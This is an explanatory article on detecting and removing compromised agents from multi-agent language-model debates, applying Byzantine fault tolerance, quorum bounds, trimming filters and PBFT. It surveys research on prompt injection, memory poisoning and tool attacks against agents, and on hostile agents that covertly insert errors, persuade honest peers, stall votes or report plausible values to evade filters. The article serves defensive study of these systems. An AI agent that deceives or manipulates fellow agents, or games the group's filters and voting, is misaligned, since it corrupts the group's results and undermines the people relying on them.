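# Removing suspected agents from a running multi-agent debate: what Byzantine fault tolerance, quarantine and circuit breakers offer

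## The problem: a suspected agent in a debate that is still running

In multi-agent debate, several language models work on the same question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. Each participant is an agent, meaning a language model with its instructions, memory and any tools it can use, such as web search. Debate is vulnerable because every agent reads what every other agent writes. If an attacker controls one agent, or if one malfunctions, its messages reach the whole group, and the person or program running the debate has to decide whether to remove it before the vote.

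Engineers of distributed systems (groups of computers that cooperate over a network) have worked on a version of this problem since around 1980. Some of their methods make a few bad members harmless by outvoting them, while others find the bad members and disconnect them. The engineers designed these methods for machines running ordinary programs, which differ in important ways from a group of language models.

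### One debate, round by round

The debate procedure comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. In the first round, each agent answers alone. The program running the debate then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. It repeats this step for a fixed number of rounds. In the version that later became standard, which *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) sets out formally, the program then takes the most common final answer. Taking the most common first-round answer instead gives a plain majority vote, the usual baseline for debate.

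In an experiment by Du and colleagues, three copies of ChatGPT debating for two rounds solved 81.8% of arithmetic problems, against 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion. Whether discussion helps in general is less settled. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares two theoretical results from 2025 that seem to conflict. Hu and colleagues proved that debate beats a vote over the first answers under certain conditions. Choi and colleagues proved that in a symmetric model, expected correctness stays the same from one round to the next, so discussion adds nothing on average. This matters for security because discussion also lets a hostile agent influence the other agents, whereas in a group that only votes, it can affect the result only through its own vote.

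Take seven agents answering a multiple-choice question with options A to D, where B is correct. Agents 6 and 7 are hostile and want the group to choose C. (Seven is the smallest group that meets the classical condition for tolerating two such members, n ≥ 3f + 1.) The debate lasts three rounds, and the vote counts the answers from the third. Here is one way it could go:

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 (hostile) | Agent 7 (hostile) | Leading answer |
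|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B | D | C | C | B, with 4 |
| 2 | B | B | B | B | C | C | C | B, 4 to 3 |
| 3 | B | B | B | C | C | C | C | C, 4 to 3 |

Agent 5 made an honest mistake in its first answer, then read two confident arguments for C and switched. Agent 4 saw three agents backing C and switched too. This example is invented, but Du and colleagues noted that their agents were "agreeable" and found that prompts which made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

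How much a removal achieves depends on its timing. Removing agents 6 and 7 just before the vote lets B win by three to two. If the debate runs one round longer and agent 3 also switches to C, removing the same two agents leaves C ahead by three to two.

### Where to cut

Removing agent 6 can mean several things. The program can stop delivering its messages to the others, as *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does. After each round, a neural network scores every agent based on the graph of who wrote what to whom, and the system deletes the outgoing links of the agents it flags. Agent 6 can still read the discussion. Cutting its incoming messages too would keep it from tailoring its arguments to what the others have written. For an honest agent that has started to waver, blocking incoming messages may be the only cut worth making, since it keeps the bad arguments away.

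An agent's vote is separate from its messages. It may still be able to vote when nobody reads its messages, or to persuade the others when it has no vote. Its access to tools is also separate, and an agent that can run code or send email can do damage that no vote will undo.

Messages that a suspected agent has already sent are hard to deal with. By the time anyone suspects agent 6, its first argument is already in six other prompts. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) reports that ordinary debate is vulnerable to wrong answers carried over from the previous round, even without an attacker, and proposes hiding such messages. (The "masking" in that title is not the fault-tolerance term explained below.) Hiding the message does not undo what agent 5 concluded from it, and an infected agent, one that has adopted the attacker's false content, will keep repeating it. *Isolation as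 a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that rolling back is much harder than with a single agent when agents also write to a shared memory.

### How an agent turns bad

Agent 6 might have been given hostile instructions from the start, or it might have begun as an honest agent and been compromised later. Wang and colleagues describe an agent by its model, role, memory and tools, and they sort attacks by the part they enter through. Prompt injection inserts the attacker's text into the agent's instructions, either directly or through something the agent reads, such as a web page. Memory poisoning plants false records of earlier conversations or false entries in a database the agent consults. Tool attacks exploit the external programs the agent calls.

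Wang and colleagues also measured how the attack success rate (the share of cases in which the attack gets its intended result) changed between the opening round and round three when nobody intervened. With GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain, it rose from 29.1% to 45.9% for injected prompts on commonsense questions, from 8.8% to 18.1% for poisoned memory and from 3.1% to 36.5% for tool attacks. But with GPT-4o on grade-school maths, it fell from 14.2% to 10.8%, perhaps because the other agents could check the sums.

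An agent may also be wrong without any attacker being involved, which is why *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) distinguishes faulty agents from adversarial ones. These cases look alike from the outside, because observers see only an agent arguing for C, but they call for different responses. Deleting an injected web page may restore an agent to full use. Deleting text does not stop an attacker who can issue hostile instructions again. An agent that has only made a mistake may be the best member of the group on the next question.

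### What one faulty agent costs

Huang, Zhou and colleagues measured the damage in six existing multi-agent systems, two for each of three structures (*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, ICML 2025). In a linear system each agent passes its work to the next, in a flat system the agents talk back and forth as equals, and in a hierarchical system a higher-level agent, such as a judge, receives the work of several others. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 trick arithmetic questions, 100 sentences to translate and 80 judgements of which of two texts is better.

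In each run of the main experiment they made one agent faulty, and the others did not know. They did this in two ways. One method rewrites the agent's role description so that the agent slips in errors on its own while trying to avoid notice. The other leaves the agent alone and inserts errors into its messages. Scores run from 0 to 100:

| Structure | GPT-3.5, healthy | Rewritten role | Inserted errors | GPT-4o, healthy | Rewritten role | Inserted errors |
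|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55.6 | 38.2 | 38.3 | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 |
| Flat | 54.4 | 43.9 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 |
| Hierarchical | 53.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 |

On average, the faulty agent lowered scores by 23.7 points in linear systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 5.5 in hierarchical ones. Scores fell most in programming (22.6 points) and least in translation (4.7). A healthy group scored about five points higher than a single agent, but a group with one faulty member averaged below a single healthy agent in all four combinations of model and method.

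Both models are long out of date, so the absolute scores mean little now. The increase in damage from the weaker model to the stronger one is more interesting. With rewritten roles, the average loss grew from 11.4 points on GPT-3.5 to 18.2 on GPT-4o.

The evidence for hierarchy's advantage is limited. In the main experiment the faulty agent was always a worker, never the agent that produced the final result. Faults higher up did more harm. In one hierarchical system with rewritten roles, accuracy on the arithmetic questions was 16% with a faulty solver and 2% when the planner was faulty too. The set-up closest to the seven-agent debate is a side experiment in which four agents all exchange answers with each other. It scored 28% on the arithmetic questions without a fault, and 20% and 16% under the two kinds of fault. A star with one leader fell from 36% to 30% and 28%. On 50 questions, the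 fully connected group lost four and six correct answers and the star lost three and four, which is weak evidence for preferring a leader.

Huang and colleagues also recovered most of the loss in two of the weaker systems without removing any agents. They told every agent to challenge the messages it receives, and they added an inspector, honest by design, that reads and corrects all messages. Together, these changes raised a linear coding system's score from 43.3 to 75.0, compared with 76.2 when the system was healthy.

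Group structures rank differently when messages go missing than when they are wrong. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports that in one task domain, flat groups kept success rates of 94.4% to 100% when messages at a certain stage never arrived, while sequential and hierarchical groups fell to 0%. *ResMAS* (2026) similarly reports that resilience to random agent failures grows with the number of agents and of links between them. Removing an agent also stops its messages, so a flat debate should survive a removal well, even if it does less well when a lying agent stays.

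### Faults, safety and liveness

Distributed computing has names for these differences. A replica is one of several copies of a program, run on separate machines so that the service survives when one of them fails. Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, counts a component as faulty once its behaviour departs from its specification, and distinguishes two classes of failure. In a fail-stop failure, the component halts and the others can detect this. In a Byzantine failure, it may do anything, including lie and collude with other faulty components. The looser term "crash fault" covers any component that stops.

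Language-model agents can fail in both ways. *MA-Mesh* (2026) simulates the first by halting some agents mid-task, so that nothing reaches the agents after them, and the second by corrupting prompts and messages. Agents 6 and 7 in the example are Byzantine members. If the operator has picked the right agent, cutting it off completely turns it into something close to a fail-stop member, which is much easier to tolerate.

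Engineers also distinguish between safety and liveness. Safety means that no forbidden outcome occurs, which here means that the group never settles on C. Liveness means that the group eventually reaches a decision. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) score an agreement game along these lines in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, where a run can end in valid agreement, invalid agreement or a timeout. In a debate with a fixed number of rounds, liveness is nearly guaranteed, since some answer leads unless there is a tie. This changes if the rule requires a quorum, a minimum number of matching votes. If the quorum is five and the operator has removed three of the seven agents, the remaining four cannot reach a decision.

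### Masking and exclusion

Masking means reaching the right outcome despite faulty members, without identifying them. The classic statement is *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), which works out how many processors a group needs if some of them lie, and notes that the algorithm "need not reveal which processors are faulty". *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retells the problem as a story about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger. According to Lamport's note on the paper, the main reason for writing it was to give the problem its new name.

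Exclusion means identifying a suspect and cutting it off. A familiar example is the circuit breaker in web services, a software switch that stops calls to another service after repeated failures and later allows a trial call to check whether the service has recovered. For agents, the equivalent starts with a flag, a possibly mistaken judgement that an agent is suspect. Quarantine isolates a flagged agent provisionally, so the agent may later return.

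Masking doesn't require identifying the bad agent, so there is no risk of blaming the wrong one. But the bad agent stays in the group, and a second one can join it unnoticed. Avizienis and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, warn that masking will "conceal a possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy", and add that practical systems therefore usually combine it with error detection. Another reason to exclude a hostile agent from a debate is that, even if the group outvotes it in round one, it can still argue in round two.

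### Three assumptions behind the classical methods

Much of this classical work assumes that members are deterministic. Schneider requires that the sequence of requests a replica processes completely determines its outputs. Good replicas with the same inputs must then agree, so a disagreement between two replicas is evidence that one of them is faulty. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and Du and colleagues saw copies of one model give a range of answers to the same question. Agent 5's answer of D in round one was therefore evidence only that the question was hard.

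The methods also assume that members outside the faulty set are right, or at least that treating them as right does no harm. Lamport and colleagues observe that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan could be called bad. But when a question has a correct answer, a close vote can be swung to a wrong one. Avizienis and colleagues add that identical copies protect only against faults that occur independently in each copy, and seven copies of one model may well share the same misconception.

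Finally, Byzantine fault tolerance assumes that reading a faulty member's message doesn't make a good member faulty. A loyal general who hears "retreat" from a traitor records it as one report among several and keeps following the same algorithm. In a debate, though, an agent may be convinced by an argument it reads. When Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) put one trained persuader among three honest agents in *Persuasion from Within*, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 68.9% to 25.4%. By round three of the seven-agent example, four agents are arguing for C, so the group no longer fits the limit of f = 2 faulty members.

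## How many faulty members a vote can absorb

The limit of two faulty members among seven comes from a short counting argument, which assumes that good members stay good whatever they read.

Suppose a group acts on an answer only once q of its n members have voted for it, and up to f members are Byzantine. The Byzantine members may stay silent, so the good members must be able to form a quorum by themselves, which requires q ≤ n − f. The Byzantine members may also tell some agents that they back B and others that they back C, so that part of the group sees a quorum for B and another part sees one for C. Any two quorums share at least 2q − n members. Requiring 2q − n > f ensures that they share a good member, who votes only once, so they cannot support different answers. Substituting the largest permitted quorum, q = n − f, gives n − 2f > f, or n ≥ 3f + 1.

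With n = 7 and f = 2, the quorum is five. The five good members can fill it alone, and two quorums of five share at least three members, of whom at most two are hostile. With six members, only four are good, so the quorum can be no larger than four, and two quorums of four may share only the two hostile agents. Agents 1 and 2 would then see four votes for B while agents 3 and 4 saw four for C. The seven-member group's slack, n − 3f − 1, is zero.

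In the previous section's debate, a quorum of five would have prevented both the wrong decision and the right one, because neither B nor C ever had more than four votes. The condition n ≥ 3f + 1 ensures that there are enough good members to fill a quorum, but they fill it only if they vote for the same thing. Many fault-tolerant protocols arrange this by having a leader propose one value, which the others endorse after checking that the leader has not also proposed a conflicting one.

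### What timing and signatures change

The bound depends on what members know about message delays. A synchronous system has a known limit on delay, so a member that misses the deadline has failed. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) defines an intermediate case, one version of which has a fixed limit that nobody knows in advance. With no limit on delay, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee exact agreement if even one member may fail.

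Signatures matter because members pass on what they have heard. Without them, an agent that hears "B" from agent 6, and hears from agent 7 that agent 6 said "C", cannot tell which of the two is lying. If agent 6 has to sign its messages, agent 7 cannot invent one, and two contradictory signed messages convict agent 6. This helps only if the contradiction surfaces before anyone acts, which is why signatures lower the bound in synchronous systems and not in partially synchronous ones. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) collects the limits for different kinds of failure, and *Partial Synchrony for Free* (2024) gives the synchronous bound with and without a cryptographic set-up:

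| Timing | Kind of failure | Condition | Smallest group for f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partially synchronous | Byzantine, even with signatures | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 7 |
| Synchronous, no signatures | Byzantine | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 7 |
| Synchronous, signatures | Byzantine | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 5 |
| Partially synchronous | Members only halt | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 5 |
| Synchronous | Members only halt | n ≥ f + 1 | 3 |

The third row needs a qualification. With signatures and synchrony, members can settle on a common value for any n > f, given f + 1 rounds of messages. But *A Formally Verified Protocol for Log Replication with Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020) points out that an outsider asking for the result still needs a correct majority, because it cannot tell which members to believe. A correct majority is also necessary if the group must adopt any answer that all its correct members share. Suppose two of four members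 say B and the other two say C. The group must choose B if the C pair is hostile and C if the B pair is hostile, but the votes look the same in both cases. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) uses this split to prove that no signature scheme removes the requirement.

In the debates of Du and colleagues, all messages pass through one program. If that program is trustworthy, it imposes a deadline on each round and prevents agents from sending different messages to different recipients, which makes the case for 3f + 1 much weaker. The case applies fully when agents with different owners exchange messages directly.

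### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

The standard protocol for this harder setting comes from Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, usually shortened to PBFT. It performs state machine replication, the approach that Schneider described, in which every replica runs the same deterministic program. The replicas have to agree on the order in which they carry out requests. At any time one replica is the leader, or primary, and the others are backups. The period under one leader is a view, and leadership rotates by view number. For n = 3f + 1, a request goes through these steps (the counts in brackets are for seven replicas):

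1. A client sends its request to the primary.
2. In the pre-prepare phase, the primary gives the request a sequence number and announces it to the backups. A backup accepts the announcement only if the signatures are valid and it has not accepted a different request under that number in the same view.
3. In the prepare phase, each backup that accepted tells all the other replicas. A replica regards the request as prepared once it holds the primary's announcement and 2f matching messages from different backups (five replicas in all).
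4. In the commit phase, each replica that has prepared the request tells the others so. After 2f + 1 matching commit messages (five, which may include its own), it executes the request in sequence and replies.
5. The client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas (three) have sent the same one, since at least one of them must be good.

The prepare phase uses the quorum argument. Two different requests cannot both gather five supporters for the same number, because a good replica would have had to support both. The commit phase preserves this agreement if the leader changes. A replica that has prepared a request holds evidence that a quorum supports it, but the other replicas may not have it yet. Five commit messages mean that at least three good replicas hold the evidence.

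If the primary is silent or sends nonsense, a view change replaces it. Each backup starts a timer when it receives a request. If the timer runs out before the backup has executed the request, the backup stops taking part in the current view and sends a view-change message with proof of every request it has prepared since its last agreed checkpoint. The next primary gathers 2f such messages from others, adds its own, and proposes the prepared requests again under their old numbers. No committed request is lost, because at least three good replicas had prepared it and the new primary has messages from five of the seven, so the two groups must share at least one replica.

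A hostile backup cannot force a change of leader just by requesting one, because a view change needs requests from at least f + 1 replicas. A hostile leader can force a view change by doing nothing, but a good leader takes over after at most f bad ones in a row. The waiting time doubles with each failed attempt, so good replicas eventually stay in one view long enough to finish.

A view change expels nobody. The deposed primary becomes a backup, keeps receiving messages and voting, and in a group of seven leads again seven views later. Castro and Liskov avoided expulsion because two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, removed replicas that appeared to have failed, which let an attacker delay good replicas "until they are tagged as faulty and excluded from the replica group". Delaying a good replica is usually easier than taking it over. In PBFT, a wrong suspicion delays the group but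 does not remove a good member. Timing affects only liveness, and safety holds however late the messages are. An operator who removes an agent from a debate because it answered slowly gives up this protection against delay attacks.

The protocol guarantees order and consistency. When a backup votes for a request, it confirms that it has seen that request, and no other, under that number, but not that the request is sensible. Castro and Liskov note that a faulty client can write garbage into a shared file and the good replicas will store it. He and Yu (2026) make the same distinction in *The Honest Quorum Problem* for language models that vote on whether an action is permissible. They point out that a valid quorum can approve an invalid action even if every voter follows the protocol.

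Castro and Liskov built a file server on PBFT that ran 3% slower than an ordinary unreplicated one in their benchmark, although the software they tested did not yet implement view changes. They assumed that replicas fail independently, and recommended using different code, operating systems and administrators to make this plausible. Because the replicas must be deterministic, the protocol has a special procedure for values such as clock readings. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* describes a later version that also recovers the replicas periodically.

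### Numbers: approximate agreement and trimming

Members estimating a number may not need identical answers. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1985) requires only that good members end up within a chosen distance of each other, with every final value inside the range of the good members' starting values. They can do this even when message delays have no limit, which makes exact agreement impossible.

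The central step is a filter in which each member sorts the values it has received, together with its own, drops the f lowest and the f highest, and computes its next value from the rest. With f = 2 and the values 0, 18, 20, 21, 22, 24 and 50, the filter leaves 20, 21 and 22, which average 21. If the member that reported 50 reports 5,000 instead, the plain average of all seven values rises from about 22 to 729, while the trimmed average stays at 21.

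Every value that survives the filter lies within the range of the good values. If a surviving value were higher than every good value, it would have to come from a bad member, and so would the f values above it that the filter removed. That would make f + 1 bad members, one more than the assumption allows. The same reasoning applies at the low end.

The filter does not identify the hostile members. If 0 and 50 came from them, it has also discarded the honest values 18 and 24. A cleverer adversary can evade trimming by reporting plausible values, as Anand and Pappas (2026) point out in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. If both hostile members report 24 instead of 0 and 50, one 24 remains after trimming and the average rises from 21 to 22.3. But with good values of 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24, no two hostile reports can push a trimmed average below 19.7 or above 22.3. Even if the hostile members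 send different numbers to different readers, the good members are at most 2.7 apart after one round, down from 6. Further rounds bring them closer together, provided that n ≥ 3f + 1 and that they follow the rule for computing the next value. Anand and Pappas stress the second condition because the theorem guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists, and does not cover whatever rule a group happens to use.

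### When not everyone hears everyone

Trimming can prevent agreement in a sparse network even when no member is hostile. Suppose eight members are split into two groups of four, and each member hears everyone in its own group and one partner in the other. The left group starts at 0, the right group starts at 10, and everyone trims with f = 1. A member on the left sees four zeros, counting its own, and a single 10. It drops the 10 as the highest value and one zero as the lowest, so it stays at 0. The right group stays at 10 for the same reason, and the two groups never agree.

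This network is well connected by the usual measure, since at least four members would have to be removed to separate any of the others from each other. Anand and Pappas recall the classical condition for some agreement algorithm to exist in such a network, which is n ≥ 3f + 1 and connectivity greater than 2f. This eight-member network meets both requirements for f = 1. An algorithm that relays messages along several separate routes could therefore succeed where trimming, which uses only what each member hears directly, gets stuck.

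Trimming requires a property called robustness, which Zhang and Sundaram (2011) defined in *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries*. A set of members is r-reachable if at least one member has r or more neighbours outside the set. A network is r-robust if, for every two non-empty, non-overlapping sets, at least one is r-reachable. The eight-member network is only 1-robust, because nobody on either side has two neighbours on the other. Seven members who all hear each other form a 4-robust network, because the smaller of any two such sets has at most three members, each of whom hears at least four outsiders.

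*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) reports that trimming leads to agreement if the network is (2f + 1)-robust and no good member has more than f bad neighbours. A member needs 2f + 1 outside values to be sure of keeping one, because trimming can remove f at the top and f at the bottom. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) notes that for every f there is a 2f-robust network on which trimming fails. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, since a fully connected group of seven is not 5-robust but can still handle two bad members by the method of Dolev and colleagues.

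### Options A to D have no extremes

The answers in a multiple-choice debate have no natural order for the filter to sort by. Numbering the options 1 to 4 would make A and D the "extremes" only because of their place in the alphabet, and the midpoint between a vote for A and a vote for C would be B, which neither voter supports.

Splitting the choice into yes-or-no questions does not solve the problem. The group could encode A as 00, B as 01, C as 10 and D as 11, and agree on each digit separately. But if the good members are divided between B and C, they disagree about both digits, and the procedure may settle on 0 twice, which is A, or on 1 twice, which is D. *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2012) acknowledges that unless the good members all start with the same value, they can agree on one that none of them held. The usual definition of consensus permits this because it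 constrains the result only when the good members are unanimous. The problem does not arise with two options, because each has a good supporter whenever the good members are divided.

Neiger (1993), in *Distributed Consensus Revisited*, a report that preceded a 1994 journal paper, therefore studied a stricter problem, now known as strong consensus, in which the agreed value must be the initial value of some good member. He showed that the number of good members this requires depends on the number of possible values, m. The setting is a fully connected network with arbitrary faults, and Siu, Chin and Yang (1998), in *Reaching strong consensus in the presence of mixed failure types*, state the limit for synchronous networks as the whole-number part of (n − 1)/max(m, 3). Equivalently, n must be at least max(m, 3) × f + 1:

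| Possible answers (m) | Smallest group for f = 1 | Smallest group for f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 11 | 21 |

Seven agents choosing among four options can therefore tolerate one hostile member in this sense, but not two. The University of Illinois' *Homework 1 Solution Sketch* gives a short proof. Suppose there are eight agents, all honest, with two holding each option. An agent that holds A must allow that the two agents holding B may be the hostile ones, in which case no good member holds B and the group must not choose it. The same goes for C and D, so this agent can safely settle only on A. The same reasoning limits every other agent to its own option, so they cannot agree. With nine agents, some option must receive at least three votes, and at least one of those must come from a good member. The agents can first establish what each of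 them said, using the older algorithms that require n > 3f, and then take the most common answer.

A trusted program that shows everyone the same messages helps little here. The Illinois solution shows that with such a broadcast channel the requirement is n ≥ mf + 1, where n is the number of agents, m the number of options and f the number of faulty agents. With two faulty agents, this lowers the minimum from seven agents to five for two options, but the minimum for four options is still nine. If a question is so open-ended that there are at least as many possible answers as agents, the guarantee fails with a single hostile member, because every good agent might have a different answer. Real groups usually cluster on a few answers, so these worst cases may be rare, but an attacker will prefer questions where they occur.

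Siu and colleagues also extended the bound to groups in which a members behave arbitrarily and d members only fail to send messages, a failure the others can detect. The condition becomes n > max(m, 3) × a + d. A four-option debate with two hostile agents therefore needs more than eight members. If the operator correctly identifies one of the two and silences it completely, the debate needs more than five, so a group of seven is large enough.

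Even strong consensus is a weak requirement, since agent 5's mistaken D in the first round would count as a legitimate result. *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) requires the group to choose the most common answer among its good members. It proves that no algorithm can guarantee this when the leading answer is ahead of the next by f votes or fewer. In its example, seven good members vote 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and three hostile members also vote 1, which wins by five to three.

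In the seven-agent debate, B led by four votes to one among the good members after rounds one and two, enough to withstand two hostile votes. By the end of round three, persuasion had cut that lead to three to two, and the hostile votes reversed the result.

Xu and colleagues also propose a protocol that returns either the good members' most common answer or nothing. An operator can get a similar assurance by accepting the leading answer only if it is more than f votes ahead of every other answer in the full count, including hostile votes. Under this rule, many debates would end without a decision. The seven agents would never have reached one, since B's largest lead in the full count was two.

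Another approach, when the answers have no natural order, is to have members rank them. *Byzantine Preferential Voting* (Melnyk and Wang, 2018) gives an algorithm for combining such rankings that tolerates a constant fraction of Byzantine members. Its validity condition requires only that the result rank B above C if every good member does. When the good members disagree about B and C, the condition allows either order.

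For language models, *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* proposes sorting answers by quality. Each agent's own model scores every answer it receives from 0 to 1 for correctness, and the agent discards up to f of the lowest-scoring answers among those it rates below its own. Because agents discard answers only from the low end, the network needs to be only (f + 1)-robust instead of (2f + 1)-robust. Hostile agents cannot inflate their ratings by claiming to be confident, since the receiving agent does the scoring. The method guarantees that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This protects the group only as far as the scoring model can tell good arguments from bad ones. If agent 4 finds the case for C more convincing than its own case for B, and so scores it higher, the filter will not remove C.

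## Agreement rules tested on groups of language models

The condition n ≥ 3f + 1 guarantees that a procedure for reaching agreement exists, but agents in a debate don't run that procedure unless somebody builds it in. Otherwise, they read a prompt and write whatever seems sensible. Recent experiments have measured how well they reach agreement this way.

### Agreeing on a number by talking

Berdoz and colleagues gave their agents a very easy agreement problem. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer it to any other. In every round, the agents propose numbers with short justifications, read each other's proposals and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result is valid only if all the honest agents hold the same number at the end and at least one of them started with it.

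The agents ran on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 and 16. Across 600 runs with no hostile agents, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. Runs that failed usually ran out of time.

Agents running a few lines of code would have won every one of these games in a single round. If all the agents share their starting numbers and adopt the median (the lower of the two middle numbers, since each group has an even number of agents), they agree on a number that one of them held. The language models could exchange all the information they needed, but they had no shared rule for using it.

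Berdoz and colleagues also compared instructions that warned of possible hostile agents with instructions that did not. There were no hostile agents in either case, but with Qwen3-14B the warning cut valid agreement from 75.4% to 59.1% and doubled the time it took. In a different setting, however, Huang and colleagues told every agent to challenge what it read, which helped recover much of the accuracy lost to a faulty agent. A warning may therefore make a group more accurate but less able to reach a conclusion.

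Berdoz and colleagues combined eight honest Qwen3-14B agents with one to four hostile ones and ran each mix 25 times. The hostile agents could propose anything, but they had to send the same message to everyone and could not block other agents' messages. Even one hostile agent made the success rate collapse. The groups rarely settled on an invalid number and mostly timed out.

The stopping rule explains part of this. Stopping takes six of the nine votes, or two-thirds, so with one hostile agent the game can stop even if two of the eight honest agents don't vote to stop. With two hostile agents only one honest agent can hold out, and with three or four none can. The instructions to the hostile agents recommended voting to continue, which carries no penalty for them and, when there are enough of them, gives every undecided honest agent a veto. The limit on strong consensus from the previous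 section also means that no procedure could have guaranteed a valid result with 51 possible numbers and nine agents, one of them hostile, although the median rule would still succeed most of the time.

Berdoz and colleagues tested only one hostile strategy, and their attackers were told to prevent agreement and had no number of their own to promote. The results therefore don't rule out that hostile agents can mislead a group as well as delay it. In the seven-agent debate, agents 6 and 7 are trying to get the group to choose C, and the program counts the votes after round three whether or not the agents are ready. Stalling would not help them, so they have good reason to try persuading the others.

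### Trimming proposals before the agents read them

Anand and Pappas played a similar game with 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, and added a growing number of hostile ones. They required only that the honest agents end on the same number, whoever first proposed it. The classical condition holds for up to seven hostile agents in this setup, but agreement broke down with far fewer. In one set of ten trials per setting, the groups agreed in 70% of trials with no hostile agents, 10% with two and 30% with four. With six, no group agreed, whether the limit was 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

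Anand and Pappas then added ordinary code that applies the trimming filter from the previous section to each agent's incoming messages before each prompt, with f set to the true number of hostile agents. A language model still chooses the next number, so the classical convergence proof does not apply. Agreement still rose to about 100% in the main experiment, which had 30 trials per setting, and stayed at 90% or more when they varied the randomness of the model's output.

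These adversaries were very easy to filter out. Their prompts told some of them to propose numbers near 0 and others to propose numbers near 50, without mentioning the filter, so it deleted their proposals first. Plausible numbers from the middle of the range could have survived, as in the previous section's example. The filter also kept working with more than seven hostile agents. This is consistent with the theory that some adversary can defeat any procedure beyond that limit, because these adversaries were not that capable.

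Even with no hostile agents, deleting the six highest and six lowest proposals raised agreement from 60% to 100% over ten trials. This left only the middle three of the fifteen proposals, and a small model probably finds it easier to settle on a number after reading a few similar ones than after reading a scattered list. Some of the benefit therefore comes from better coordination, which would be useful even in a group that nobody is attacking. On a network where not every agent hears all the others, the honest agents already agreed most of the time within the classical limit, and trimming added little.

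### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

The options in a multiple-choice debate have no middle for a group to converge on, so several designs weigh the answers by how trustworthy they seem. The most striking claim comes from Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, who report good results with six malicious agents out of seven. The classical limit for seven is two. Their method, CP-WBFT (short for confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance), has three steps:

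1. Each agent answers the question, and the system attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to the answer.
2. Each agent compares its confidence with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour.
3. The system chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only as a tie-breaker.

The agent can state its confidence as a number along with its answer. The confidence can also come from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to tell right answers from wrong ones.

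In a network where every agent receives every other agent's messages, stated confidence raised the agents' average accuracy from 70% to 90% on grade-school maths. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game, average accuracy rose only from 26% to 30%, and the group was right on three questions out of ten. The probe raised accuracy from 14% to 100% on both kinds of question.

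Zheng and colleagues' definition of "malicious" explains most of this. The six malicious agents were weaker models trying to answer correctly. They were either GPT-3.5-turbo agents alongside one GPT-4o-mini, or Llama 3 agents alongside one Llama 3.1. They followed the protocol, and the prompt for the maths questions asked them to assess their confidence honestly. Each test used ten questions, chosen because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one wrong.

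Even with that selection, the weaker models were often right in the maths test with stated confidence. Average accuracy before the agents exchanged anything was 70%, or 4.9 of the seven agents per question. If the strong agent was always right, the "malicious" ones were right about 65% of the time. The probe faced a harder test, with a starting accuracy of 14%, or one agent in seven. But the same probes classified only 84% to 85% of a larger set of maths answers correctly, so a perfect score on ten questions probably overstates their accuracy.

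These results are consistent with the bound n ≥ 3f + 1, which applies when Byzantine members may do anything and the good members can't reliably identify them. CP-WBFT adds a signal that separates good answers from bad ones, and in the experiment even the bad agents report it truthfully. With a truthful signal, a group can follow a single reliable member and ignore any number of others.

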